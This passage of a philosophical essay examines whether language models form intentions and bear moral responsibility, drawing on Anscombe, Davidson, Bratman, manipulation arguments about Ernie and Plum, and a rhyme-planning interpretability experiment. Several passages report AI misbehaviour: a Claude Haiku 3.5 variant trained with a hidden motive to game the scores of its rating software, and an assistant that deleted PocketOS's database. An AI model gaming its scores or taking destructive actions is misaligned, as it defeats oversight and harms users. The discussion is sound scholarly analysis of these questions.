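The rhyme experiment provides some of that evidence, because it shows what the model was working towards without relying on the model's own account. Whether that amounts to an intention depends on what intentions are. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, where "why?" asks for the agent's reason. For example, a man asked why he is moving his arm up and down might answer that he is working a pump, and asked why he is doing that, he might answer that he is filling a house's water tank. The question does not apply if he can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that".

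We can ask similar "why" questions about the couplet. The model wrote "like" because a comparison would lead to "rabbit", and it wrote "rabbit" because that rhymes with "grab it". The interventions support both answers, so the couplet has the order of means and ends that Anscombe was looking for.

But Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. In the case of the couplet, the researchers worked out what Haiku was doing and why. Haiku could no doubt say that it picked "rabbit" for the rhyme, but it could say the same if it had found the word at the last moment. One could test this by secretly adding "green" and asking why the line ended that way. If Haiku answered that it had wanted to describe a meadow, it would probably be making up a reason from the finished poem. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, cites a similar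 experiment by Jack Lindsey, who added representations of known concepts to models' activations and checked whether this affected what they reported about themselves. He found that the models had a limited and highly unreliable awareness of these states.

The mistaken account of the sum is weaker evidence against the model having intentions than it looks, since nobody can describe how their own brain adds 6 and 9. It is still some evidence, because people carry the 1 on purpose, and the model's account included that step when the model had apparently not taken it.

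Another of Anscombe's examples helps with the objection that a model trained to predict text merely predicted that the line would end in "rabbit". A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a prediction is like the detective's. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

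The "rabbit" state worked more like the shopper's list. When the researchers replaced it with "green", the model wrote a different poem instead of correcting the state to match the poem. A defender of the objection could reply that a model that predicted an ending in "green" would also write the words that usually come before such an ending. That is true, but the prediction would then bring about the predicted ending, which makes it hard to distinguish from a plan.

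### Davidson's beliefs and desires

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it causes it. The reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. For example, someone might go to the kitchen because they want a drink and believe there is one there.

The couplet gives unusually good evidence that the model's choice of a rhyme word in advance affects the line it writes. Psychologists can seldom remove one of a person's wants and see what changes, but Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's internal representation of "rabbit" and the line changed. The model ended the line with another word that rhymed, roughly as one would expect if it wanted a rhyme and "rabbit" was only a means to it.

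Davidson knew that an act isn't intentional just because a desire and a belief caused it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber realises that he could do this by letting go, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. The line ending in "green" is similar. The added feature caused the ending, but a desire to finish the couplet gives no reason to choose a word that doesn't rhyme. "Rabbit" does rhyme, so it is a much better candidate for something the model intended.

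It is less clear that the model's states are beliefs and desires. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selects animals for reproducing, but animals with accurate beliefs about where predators are tend to reproduce more. Keeping track of what is true could similarly help a network predict text, and it takes experiments to find out whether a given network does so. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested two methods of reading beliefs from a model's activations and found that the methods could fail when a sentence contained the word "not".

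*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that, to count as a belief, a representation should be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The experiment shows that the "rabbit" state meets the last requirement. But a word like "rabbit" can't be true or false. In Davidson's account, the belief would be that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". The link from the sound features to the "rabbit" features may serve as that belief, or it may be a bare association that the model uses for nothing else.

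In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from interpretationism, a theory close to Dennett's, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. On that theory, the model would want a rhyme if that desire explained its couplets better than the alternatives did. A desire to predict the next word would be a poor explanation of a finished chatbot's behaviour, because its answers to strangers' questions are far more patient than most of the text it learned from. Like Dennett, an interpretationist wouldn't need to find a separate desire among the model's features.

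### Bratman's plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman described intentions as commitments that shape a person's later thinking in ways that beliefs and desires alone don't. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She has to work out how to get there. She turns down a Friday dinner invitation and doesn't reconsider the trip every morning, though she would if her sister fell ill. She may have wanted to go for weeks, but wanting to go didn't by itself lead her to do any of this.

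Haiku's plan served some of the same functions on a tiny scale. Once "rabbit" was in place, the model had to find words that would lead to it, and the comparison was a solution. The plan also steered the model away from other lines, including the one about a powerful habit. But it lasted for only seven words. (In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break.) Nothing in the experiment shows the model reconsidering its plan or fitting it together with other plans. The "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, and later words drew on what the model had stored there, so the plan was stable in the way a written list is.

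A better test of commitment would be to interrupt the line, for instance by forcing the model to write an awkward word halfway through. A model committed to "rabbit" would look for another way to reach it, and would give it up only if the new word made some other ending clearly better. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a similar test for whole AI systems in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, including foresight and whether it keeps to a plan through interruptions, and average the scores. They have not yet tried out the scale and don't claim that a high score would make a system a moral agent.

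They point out that designers largely decide how well a system would do, because designers choose how much memory it has and how far ahead it can plan. A coding agent that writes its plan in a file and rereads it every few minutes can keep to the plan for hours. This agent fits Bratman's account much better than the model writing the couplet does, even if the network inside it is no better at planning rhymes. The commitment would then belong to the network and the file together, as Voyager's skills belonged to GPT-4 and the skill library together.

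### Keshet on commitment and authorship

Keshet denies that language models have commitments of the kind that responsibility requires. His argument has these steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This sort of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
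4. Language models have neither the states nor the ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

To support the first step, he compares someone who deliberately deceives another with someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver's act expresses a commitment, however bad, and we can ask the deceiver to answer for it. The second step concerns what might be called authorship. A person who intends to keep a promise can later see whether she kept it, and can accept a failure as her own.

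According to Keshet, a model takes no position on what it writes. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and later write a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They may produce several solutions and select the most common one, but he doesn't think they recognise any of the solutions as a reason.

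The rhyme experiment casts doubt on part of the fourth step. Keshet describes what models do as statistical selection, and contrasts this with evaluating alternatives. But Haiku had two candidate endings active before it began the line, and the stronger one shaped the words that followed. This is more than picking a likely next word, though it may not be deliberation. A statistical process can also be planning, just as a chess program can compare moves by doing arithmetic.

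His account of training is also incomplete. He says that a model in training always continues text written by people, never its own. This is true of the first stage, but developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a score for each answer adjusts the network. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this makes planning more useful to a model, because it has to continue from any bad beginning it wrote.

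Authorship is a stronger point. The couplet doesn't show that Haiku regarded the line as its own or would have stood by it, and its account of the sum suggests that it sometimes knows little about how it reached an answer. People contradict themselves too, but they can settle on one view and keep to it when someone points this out, as Alexander's Bob did with his prison sentences. A chatbot may also settle on one view when a user points out a contradiction, but without some form of memory it will lose the correction by the next conversation.

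Fenoglio thinks no experiment on a model could show that it has made a commitment, because he takes a commitment to be a standing within a community whose members can challenge one another, impose sanctions and withdraw trust. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a standing. His account may well be right about promises, but it is too strict for intentions. A castaway can intend to build a raft even if nobody will ever hold her to it. Likewise, a model could have a plan in Bratman's sense without owing anybody anything.

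### Choosing between 0.7 and 0.3

Keshet's paper is titled *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Sampling is the last step in producing a token, when ordinary software picks one according to the network's probabilities. Suppose that after "His hunger was" the only possibilities are "like", with a probability of 0.7, and "a", with 0.3. The software generates a number between 0 and 1 and writes "like" if the number is below 0.7.

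- If the number is 0.42, the software writes "like", and the line can go on to a starving rabbit.
- If the number is 0.83, it writes "a", and the line can go on to a powerful habit.

In a thousand runs, the software would write "like" about 700 times. A developer can change this proportion with the temperature setting. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares each probability, which gives 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09. Dividing each by their total, 0.58, gives about 0.84 for "like" and 0.16 for "a". As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "like" approaches 1.

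It would be odd to say the model chose "a" because the number came out as 0.83. The number has nothing to do with rabbits, hunger or rhyme, and the software generated it after the network had finished its calculation. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two films may have chosen to toss it, but she doesn't choose how it lands. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT's outputs vary because developers decided to build in random parameters, not because the system has an agency of its own.

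Removing the randomness doesn't show that the model made no choice, either. At a temperature of zero, the network does the same calculation and gets the same 0.7 and 0.3, and only the software's last step is different. If the calculation amounted to choosing before, it still does. Lindsey and colleagues took the most probable token at every step when they produced the couplet about the rabbit, so the plan they found didn't depend on chance. Rehak also thinks that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, but the model had an internal state for a word it hadn't yet written, which is evidence against that.

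An incompatibilist might accept all this and still say that a free choice needs real chance somewhere. A developer could add chance by taking the random numbers from a quantum device instead of a formula, but this would raise the same problem of luck as the case of the thief who might have decided not to steal.

If the model chose anything, it did so in the calculation that made "like" more probable than "a". Changing the first line could show whether that calculation responds to reasons. If the man in the poem were an addict, "a powerful habit" would fit better, and a model that responded to the sense of the poem should give "a" a higher probability. Keshet says his view is compatible with determinism, but he denies that models respond to reasons in the way a compatibilist requires. This experiment would be relevant to his claim at any temperature.

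### The model and the characters it plays

The man in the couplet wants a carrot, but nobody would say that Claude does. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and two colleagues, recommends treating a chatbot's apparent beliefs and desires as belonging to a part that it plays, such as the helpful assistant. On this view, even the desire for a rhyme, which is easier to attribute to Claude, would belong to a part, that of a poet who likes rhymes.

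Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks questions such as whether it is alive or bigger than a shoebox. The user gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot was playing someone who had chosen an object, but it had never settled on one itself. They suggest that a chatbot at any moment is playing many characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far, and that the number shrinks as the conversation goes on.

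The couplet is different because the researchers found a state for "rabbit" before the model had written anything about one. Supporters of the role-play view therefore can't say that there is never a plan behind the words, but they could still say that the plan serves the role the model is playing. If the user had asked for a poem without rhymes, the model would presumably not have planned one. But a human poet might also rhyme only because a customer asked, and she would still intend the rhyme. The difference is that she has wants of her own that stay the same from one job to the next, and supporters of the role-play view doubt that the model does.

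A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 comes closer to having these. Anthropic trained it to have a hidden motivation to score well with the software that rates its answers during training. This led it to put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and break the conventions of computer code. These behaviours have nothing else in common, so a single motivation explains them better than a separate habit for each. The motivation was hard to discover. An auditing program found it in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read English translations of the model's activations, and in under 3% when it could not.

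An interpretationist could reasonably say that this model, and not just a character, wanted those scores. Shanahan could answer that the model had learned to play one odd character almost everywhere. The longer a model plays the same part, and the more it does in that part, the more similar the two descriptions' predictions become. The damage is the same under either description, since an assistant that is only playing an engineer can delete a real database. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a chatbot playing someone fighting for survival could do as much harm as a person who was really fighting for survival.

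The difference still matters for blame. If only the character had the intention, the character would be to blame, and it lasts only as long as the conversation. The same network may be playing a poet, a tutor and a villain for other people at the same time.

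## People and robots whose characters were designed by someone else

Suppose that Claude itself, and not just a character it was playing, intended to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". A critic could still say that the choice was really Anthropic's, because Anthropic trained Claude to write what people ask for. This is a different objection from the one about determinism. Determinism requires only that earlier events fix what everyone does, while engineered determinism also requires that somebody arranged those events for that purpose.

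Philosophers have mostly approached this problem through imaginary humans. In a manipulation argument, a philosopher describes a person whose choices someone else secretly arranged, then argues that everyone in a deterministic universe is just as unfree. The argument is meant to refute compatibilism, but it is also useful for thinking about machines, because it raises the question of whether being designed makes an agent any less free than being determined does.

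### Ernie's zygote

In a case that Alfred Mele published in 2006, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state, so she can work out what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She puts together a zygote, or fertilised egg, inside a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later thinks carefully about what to do, decides that a certain action is best and does it, which brings about the event. Mele adds that Diana planned everything else Ernie does too. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the argument that Mele built on this case, which goes roughly like this:

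1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie does not act freely and bears no moral responsibility.
2. For freedom and responsibility, it makes no significant difference whether a zygote in a deterministic universe comes from Diana or from ordinary conception.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

One could defend the first premise by saying, as Tomis Kapitan did, that Diana causes Ernie's behaviour much as engineers program a robot's responses. Mele defends the second by imagining another deterministic universe, where the same zygote forms in Mary in the normal way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. In both universes, Ernie had no say in what produced the zygote, what the rest of the world was like or what the laws of nature were, so it is hard to see how one Ernie could be free and the other not. Mele is undecided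 about the first premise, so he doesn't accept the conclusion.

### Four versions of Plum

The free-will sceptic Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in smaller steps. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* gives the latest version of the first case, and Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes the other three.

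- **Case 1:** Just before Plum starts to think about White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that this will lead him to decide to kill. He would not have done so otherwise.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, with the same killing in view.
- **Case 3:** Plum's community trained him to reason in this way before he was old enough to resist.
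- **Case 4:** Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and he often reasons selfishly.

The same process in Plum's brain produces the decision each time. Pereboom's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Plum does not deserve blame in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next could explain why he would deserve blame in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. So Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4.
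4. If determinism is true, everyone who does wrong is in the same position as Plum in Case 4.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame.

The argument is about blame that people deserve just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. He doesn't think it matters that some of those factors were people, because Plum would still not deserve blame if a machine that had come into existence by chance had altered Plum's brain in the same way.

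### The conditions that Ernie and Plum meet

Compatibilists need some way to distinguish ordinary people from addicts or victims of hypnosis without appealing to determinism. Between them, Ernie and Plum meet most of the conditions that compatibilists have proposed:

- Neither acts under coercion or from an irresistible desire.
- Plum's desire to kill White agrees with his desires about what to desire, as Harry Frankfurt's theory requires.
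- Plum's selfish reasoning is in character, though he sometimes lets moral reasons win.
- Ernie is mentally healthy, has good self-control and is well enough informed to deliberate properly.
- Plum's way of deciding is responsive to reasons.

The last condition comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, says that people have the control that responsibility requires when they act from their own, suitably reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here is a way of arriving at an action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it is responsive, we keep the mechanism the same and change the reasons. A thief who would have left a coat in the shop if she had noticed a guard responds to at least one reason, while someone with an overwhelming compulsion to steal might take it anyway. (Fischer and Ravizza's full account is stricter. It requires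 an understandable pattern in the reasons a person recognises, and some of them must be moral.)

Pereboom designed Case 1 so that Plum would pass this sort of test. The neuroscientists add exactly 15 units of selfishness, which they calculate is the minimum needed to ensure that Plum kills White, because extra units are expensive. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, they would have needed 16, and with only 15 he would have spared White. Pereboom concludes that Plum's deliberation could have led him to act differently in other circumstances. The example is a little odd, because a pay rise seems more likely to improve Plum's mood than to give him a reason not to kill, but Pereboom could easily choose a better one, such as the arrival of a witness.

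### Starting from the other end

In *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), Michael McKenna accepts that the four cases are alike but denies that Plum is clearly blameless in the first. Philosophers call this a hard-line reply. McKenna starts with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. He argues that before anyone has settled the debate about determinism, it isn't clear that such a person lacks responsibility. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it isn't clear that Plum lacks it in Case 1 either.

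Pereboom answers that someone undecided about Case 4 should be open to further evidence, which Case 1 may provide. He thinks McKenna treats the undecided person as if they had ended their inquiry. But he admits that he can't call compatibilists irrational if they consider Case 1 and still think Plum is responsible.

Fischer argues similarly about Ernie. He imagines that John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. He thinks their not wanting a baby has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. It also wouldn't matter if they had wanted a baby, hoped for a particular kind of baby, or even chosen the moment of conception because they believed it would lead Ernie to do what he does at thirty. Fischer then puts Diana in their place and sees no reason to change his verdict. He calls the result a stalemate, because Ernie seems unfree if we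 start with Diana but free if we start with John and Mary.

The difference between the parents' case and Diana's may be bigger than Fischer allows. If John and Mary turn out to be right about what Ernie will do, they are lucky, whereas Diana chose this zygote because she knew what it would lead to.

### Beth's new values

On a soft-line reply, Plum is responsible in some of the cases but not in others, so the cases must differ in some relevant way. Fischer suggests that in Case 1 the mechanism behind Plum's action isn't his own. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a mechanism their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as open to praise and blame for it. A process that neuroscientists switch on for the occasion would not have this history. Plum could still be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists interfered only at the beginning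 of his life.

Several philosophers, including Demetriou (2010) in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, objected to an earlier version of Case 1. They argued that if the neuroscientists control Plum's brain the whole time, he is hardly an agent at all. Pereboom answered by having the neuroscientists press a button just once. He thinks this is the same kind of brief influence as when people behave badly after their team loses, or judge others more harshly because there is a nasty smell in the room. Compatibilists don't usually say that such influences stop people's reasoning from being their own.

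Eddy Nahmias suspected that people were reacting to something else, perhaps an assumption that if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would have turned up his selfishness until he killed White anyway. Pereboom therefore adds that the equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, by Hakli and Mäkelä, quotes an older case of Mele's in which history matters in another way. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought hard about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, or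 self-governing, and that Beth isn't, though the only relevant difference between them is how they came by their values.

Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled, meaning that she can't get rid of them or greatly weaken them, and did not arrange this herself. This doesn't explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, because Mele stipulated that any values Ernie can't shed play no part in his action. Another difference is that the brainwashers destroyed Beth's earlier values, whereas Ernie didn't exist until Diana made him and so had no earlier values to destroy.

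### Does it matter that someone planned it?

In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser accepts that Diana's planning makes Ernie unfree, but rejects Mele's second premise, that Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The atoms in a zygote can't settle thirty years of behaviour by themselves, so Diana also has to place the zygote where everything that happens to Ernie will fit his character in the way her plan requires. Nobody has matched an ordinary person to their surroundings like this.

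Schlosser accepts that a person can be responsible for an action even if someone else planned it. He imagines Eduard, who grew up normally and would make and break a certain promise in certain circumstances. If Diana arranges those circumstances, Eduard still seems responsible, because they only bring out the character he already has. Schlosser calls such circumstances eliciting. Formative circumstances, such as most of those in childhood, shape people in ways they are not responsible for. Transformative ones change people in ways they are partly responsible for, as when an adult rethinks her life after a bereavement. Schlosser's intuition is that if Diana arranged all of Eduard's formative and transformative circumstances, he would not be free, although he might have been free if the same things had happened to him by chance.

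Defenders of Mele's second premise can reply that both versions of Eduard have the same experiences, thoughts and abilities. Schlosser relies on an intuition here, and Pereboom has the opposite intuition about the machine that came into existence by chance.

Kearns argues that manipulation arguments fail whether or not the manipulation helps to make the agent unfree. If Diana's planning is part of what makes Ernie unfree, then ordinary people differ from him in an important way, and the argument doesn't show that they are unfree. If her planning plays no part, only determinism is left to make Ernie unfree, and whether determinism does that is the question in dispute. Patrick Todd responds that Diana may help people to see that Ernie is unfree without being what makes him unfree, as a dye can reveal a crack that it didn't cause. Schlosser replies that we would then need an independent reason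 to believe that Ernie is unfree.

He also considers a case in which Diana's plan goes wrong. Ernie becomes the thoughtful, self-controlled adult she intended, but he does many things she never foresaw and doesn't perform the act she wanted. His actions are just as causally determined as those of the original Ernie, yet people who are undecided about compatibilism may well think he is responsible. This suggests that people are troubled by the original case because Diana's plan succeeds.

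Someone who wants to say that people are free and machines aren't needs Schlosser's side of this dispute, because being designed can make robots less free than people only if it matters that someone planned what they would be like. If determinism makes Ernie unfree, people in a deterministic universe are no freer than robots. If neither determinism nor planning makes him unfree, having a designer doesn't stop a robot from being free.

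### Wolf's android and Ted's robot

Susan Wolf imagined an android that looks and behaves just like a human, although a programmer decides all its actions, choices and thoughts, perhaps from moment to moment. She concluded that it would be irrational to resent the android or feel grateful to it, because it only carries out its programmer's plans.

Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that this programmer is really an operator. The android is like a remotely operated submarine, and being angry at what it does makes perfect sense because the anger is at the operator. Wolf's android therefore resembles the version of Plum whose brain is controlled by neuroscientists all the time. A programmer who writes the code once and then leaves the android alone is more like Diana.

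The university's page denies that even this second android would be an agent in its own right. It describes Ted, a paranoid survivalist who builds an armed robot to guard his shack. The robot compares faces with a list of friends and shoots anyone who isn't on it. It also learns, adding people to the list when Ted opens the door and talks to them normally. When the postman is ill, the robot kills his substitute. According to the page, Ted belongs in a secure hospital and the robot should be scrapped to prevent more deaths. The page concludes that a machine's agency always comes from its designer, or from whoever rewarded and punished it in training.

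The verdict on Ted's robot is surely right, but there is a simpler explanation. The robot only matches faces and, like Alexander's blue-shooting robot, does not understand that it is hurting anyone. To test whether design matters, we would have to imagine a robot that had all the abilities of a responsible adult and differed only in its origin.

### A goal that the robot cannot shed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä imagine a robot like this. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that robots can't be morally responsible because, as products of engineering, they can't be autonomous in the relevant sense. Hakli and Mäkelä had developed the argument in their earlier paper. They noticed that critics of robot responsibility usually pick an ability that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to build it into the next model. So they grant the robot consciousness,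 emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They still think it would be more like Beth than like Ann:

1. To be responsible, an agent must be autonomous, so the values it acts on must be authentically its own.
2. A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this itself.
3. A robot needs some goal from its makers, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its results), or it would have no motive to do or learn anything.
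4. The robot cannot shed this goal, which guides everything it learns later.
5. So the robot is not responsible for actions that are rooted in that goal.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier. The son takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell this story about a robot.

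The argument has trouble excluding robots without also excluding human beings. Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in saying that a value can be compelled even if no agent instilled it. But babies are born disliking pain and wanting company. They didn't choose these motives, which drive much of their learning, and most people never lose them. If such motives make a robot's actions inauthentic, they should make a person's actions inauthentic too. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the mercenary came to act on other values. But then authenticity depends on whether an agent can revise its values, and a robot that could do so would qualify, whoever had built it.

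The third and fourth steps also make training sound too much like giving orders. Scores shape a network during training, but the trained network need not want high scores, just as a pupil who learned to write from a strict teacher need not want high marks for the rest of her life. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, discusses the possibility that training produces a system with an internal goal other than the one its designers specified. The network might be unable to shed that goal either, but it wouldn't be the one its makers chose.

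### Why companies might be different

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares machines with companies, which people also create for a purpose. He first distinguishes two ways of controlling someone. In the first, X secretly blocks everything Y might do except actions that make Z suffer, such as stealing Z's identity or ruining Z's reputation. If Y does one of these because Y wants to, Y can be responsible for it. In the second, X alters Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything but harming Z, and Y isn't responsible. Robert Kane called this second kind covert nonconstraining control, because the victims do what they want and don't know that someone else chose their wants.

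Courtenage thinks every machine is covertly manipulated by its design. The design specifies the machine's goal and how it will evaluate its options, and the machine is unaware of this influence. He adds that List's approach can't detect the manipulation, because it relies on a system's observable behaviour, where covert manipulation doesn't show.

List points out that judges don't ask whether defendants controlled the whole process that formed their characters, since that test would excuse everyone. This is a good reply to someone who thinks any outside influence removes free will. It is less convincing about manipulation, because a judge who learned that brainwashers had given the defendant new values last month would want to know more before deciding whether the defendant was responsible.

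People blame a chemicals company that dumps waste in a river to save money, but if design excuses machines, it seems that it should excuse companies too. The company can compare the cost of dumping with the cost of safe disposal, its policies can define what counts as harm, and its committees can make a decision that doesn't belong to any one member. Courtenage thinks design doesn't excuse companies because they consist of people. The board's members have free will that the company's founders did not design, and they can rewrite its policies because of their own beliefs. He says manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and in a company it is only partial. Machines have users and developers, but they are not part of the machine.

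Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that because a group can act only through its members, who stay in control of what they do, the members are responsible and the group is not. A robot, by contrast, acts without continuous human control once it is finished. Companies are therefore an unreliable standard for judging machines until it is settled whether a company's dependence on its members is a reason to blame the company or only the members.

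Courtenage argues that a machine can't escape its design through randomness or by rewriting its own code. The designers made the machine rely on randomness, and the machine will judge each change to its code by standards that came from the original design.

Courtenage takes a third suggestion more seriously, in which a robot's only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself. Its designers give it a general definition of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from the happy people it meets. Courtenage thinks such a design might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible for what it does, but he does not say how weak a design must be.

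### Three machines and the threshold

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, offers a way to make the threshold less vague. He says an agent designs something when it intentionally makes or alters the thing to give it a function, and that function explains a good part of how the thing behaves. Evolution isn't an agent, so it designs nothing in this sense. A scientist who edits one gene to protect a future child from cancer hasn't designed the child, because cancer resistance will explain very little of what the child does. Dogs are a borderline case because people have bred them selectively for so many generations. Gudmunsen counts every artificial system as designed, but thinks some designed agents could still be autonomous. We can place different machines on a scale according to how much of their behaviour their makers' purpose explains.

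Alexander's robot follows fixed rules. Its designers chose the target, the threshold and the response, so their design fully explains every shot. But even design this complete needn't be what rules out responsibility. The robot never weighs anything or understands what it does, and these would be sufficient reasons not to blame it even if it had been assembled by chance.

**A machine trained on human text.** Sekatskaya stresses that engineers don't write the rules a language model learns. Most of its training text came from people who had no plans for the model. In this respect the model is closer to the Plum of Case 3, whom a community shaped, than to Ernie. But its developers select the text, train the model further to be a helpful assistant and test the result before release. This purpose explains why Claude answers questions politely, but it explains much less about the details of its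 answers. Sekatskaya gives the example of judging a friend's mediocre novel, when one can't be both completely honest and completely kind. A model asked to do this has to find a compromise that nobody wrote down for it. She takes this as a sign that models already respond to reasons to some degree, which Keshet denies.

If only total manipulation excuses an agent, the people who wrote the text might seem to play the same role for a model as members play for a company. Courtenage could answer that a company's members take part in its decisions, while the writers take no part in the model's. That difference distinguishes the model from a company but not from an adult, whose parents and teachers also take no part in what she decides today.

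Suppose that two copies of Courtenage's happiness robot go to different homes and keep learning after release. One family laughs at blunt remarks and the other is easily hurt, so after a year one robot is frank and the other is tactful. Their design is the same, so it can't by itself explain the difference. The makers also didn't know which homes the robots would go to, so they couldn't match each robot to its circumstances as Diana did with Ernie. On Schlosser's account, this makes the robots much less like victims of manipulation.

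Courtenage's point about standards still applies, because both robots learned using a conception of happiness that came from their makers. But a child also relies on inclinations she didn't choose when she first decides whose advice to trust. If the regress removes the robots' freedom, it removes hers too, unless it matters that someone planned the robots' starting point.

Sekatskaya proposes that a digital agent develops its character freely if the changes come from within and fit its "personality frame", meaning its basic reasoning abilities, lasting preferences and higher-order goals. By this standard, the tactful robot would not develop freely if a programmer broke in and overwrote its values, as the brainwashers overwrote Beth's. Ernie would develop freely even though a designer set up his frame at the beginning and then left, because his development fits that frame perfectly.

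Learning alone does not make a machine responsible either. Ted's robot learned new faces after Ted switched it on, and it killed someone Ted may not have meant it to kill, but it was still only matching faces. A machine with a weak design could become responsible only if it also had some understanding of what it was doing to others.

### Is training a kind of upbringing?

Parents also have purposes for their children, sometimes very detailed ones. They reward and punish, and they choose what a small child hears. As in Case 3, an upbringing can be bad enough to make people doubt whether the adult deserves blame. So deliberate shaping alone doesn't distinguish a machine's training from a child's upbringing.

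Developers have far more control over a model's character than parents have over a child's, though the difference is one of degree. Developers can train a model, test it on thousands of questions, discard it and start again with different data. Parents can't choose their child's temperament or return the child to an earlier state, and the child picks up a lot from friends and strangers the parents never meet.

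The methods of raising a child and training a network seem more different in kind. A father can tell his daughter why she shouldn't lie, and she can argue with him, whereas a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a network regardless of any view the network might have. But much of what people learn in their first years also comes from imitation and reward, and it affects them before they can assess it.

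A child gradually gains a say in her own character. In Schlosser's terms, her early circumstances are formative, but later ones are increasingly transformative, and she becomes partly responsible for the adult they produce. The mercenary could still reject his father's values after he had begun to live by them. A language model, however, usually finishes training before any customer uses it. Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison a little, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. But the developers decide how to score those answers, and the model can't refuse the training.

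The most important difference between training and upbringing is therefore whether the agent comes to help form its own character. This depends on the agent's abilities, not directly on whether someone designed it. An engineer could try to build this ability into a machine, and a cruel enough community could prevent a child from developing it. The assistant that deleted PocketOS's database had very little of this ability. If it had a file to write in, it could leave itself a note to check before deleting anything, but it could not retrain itself to be more careful.

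## Experiments on when people say a robot chose freely

Philosophers who argue about Ernie and Plum rely partly on their own reactions to the cases, and those reactions differ. Researchers have also asked other people when something acts freely, including when a robot does. The answers show what leads people to see agency, choice and guilt in a machine, but it is less clear whether they are evidence about the machine itself.

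### Moving shapes

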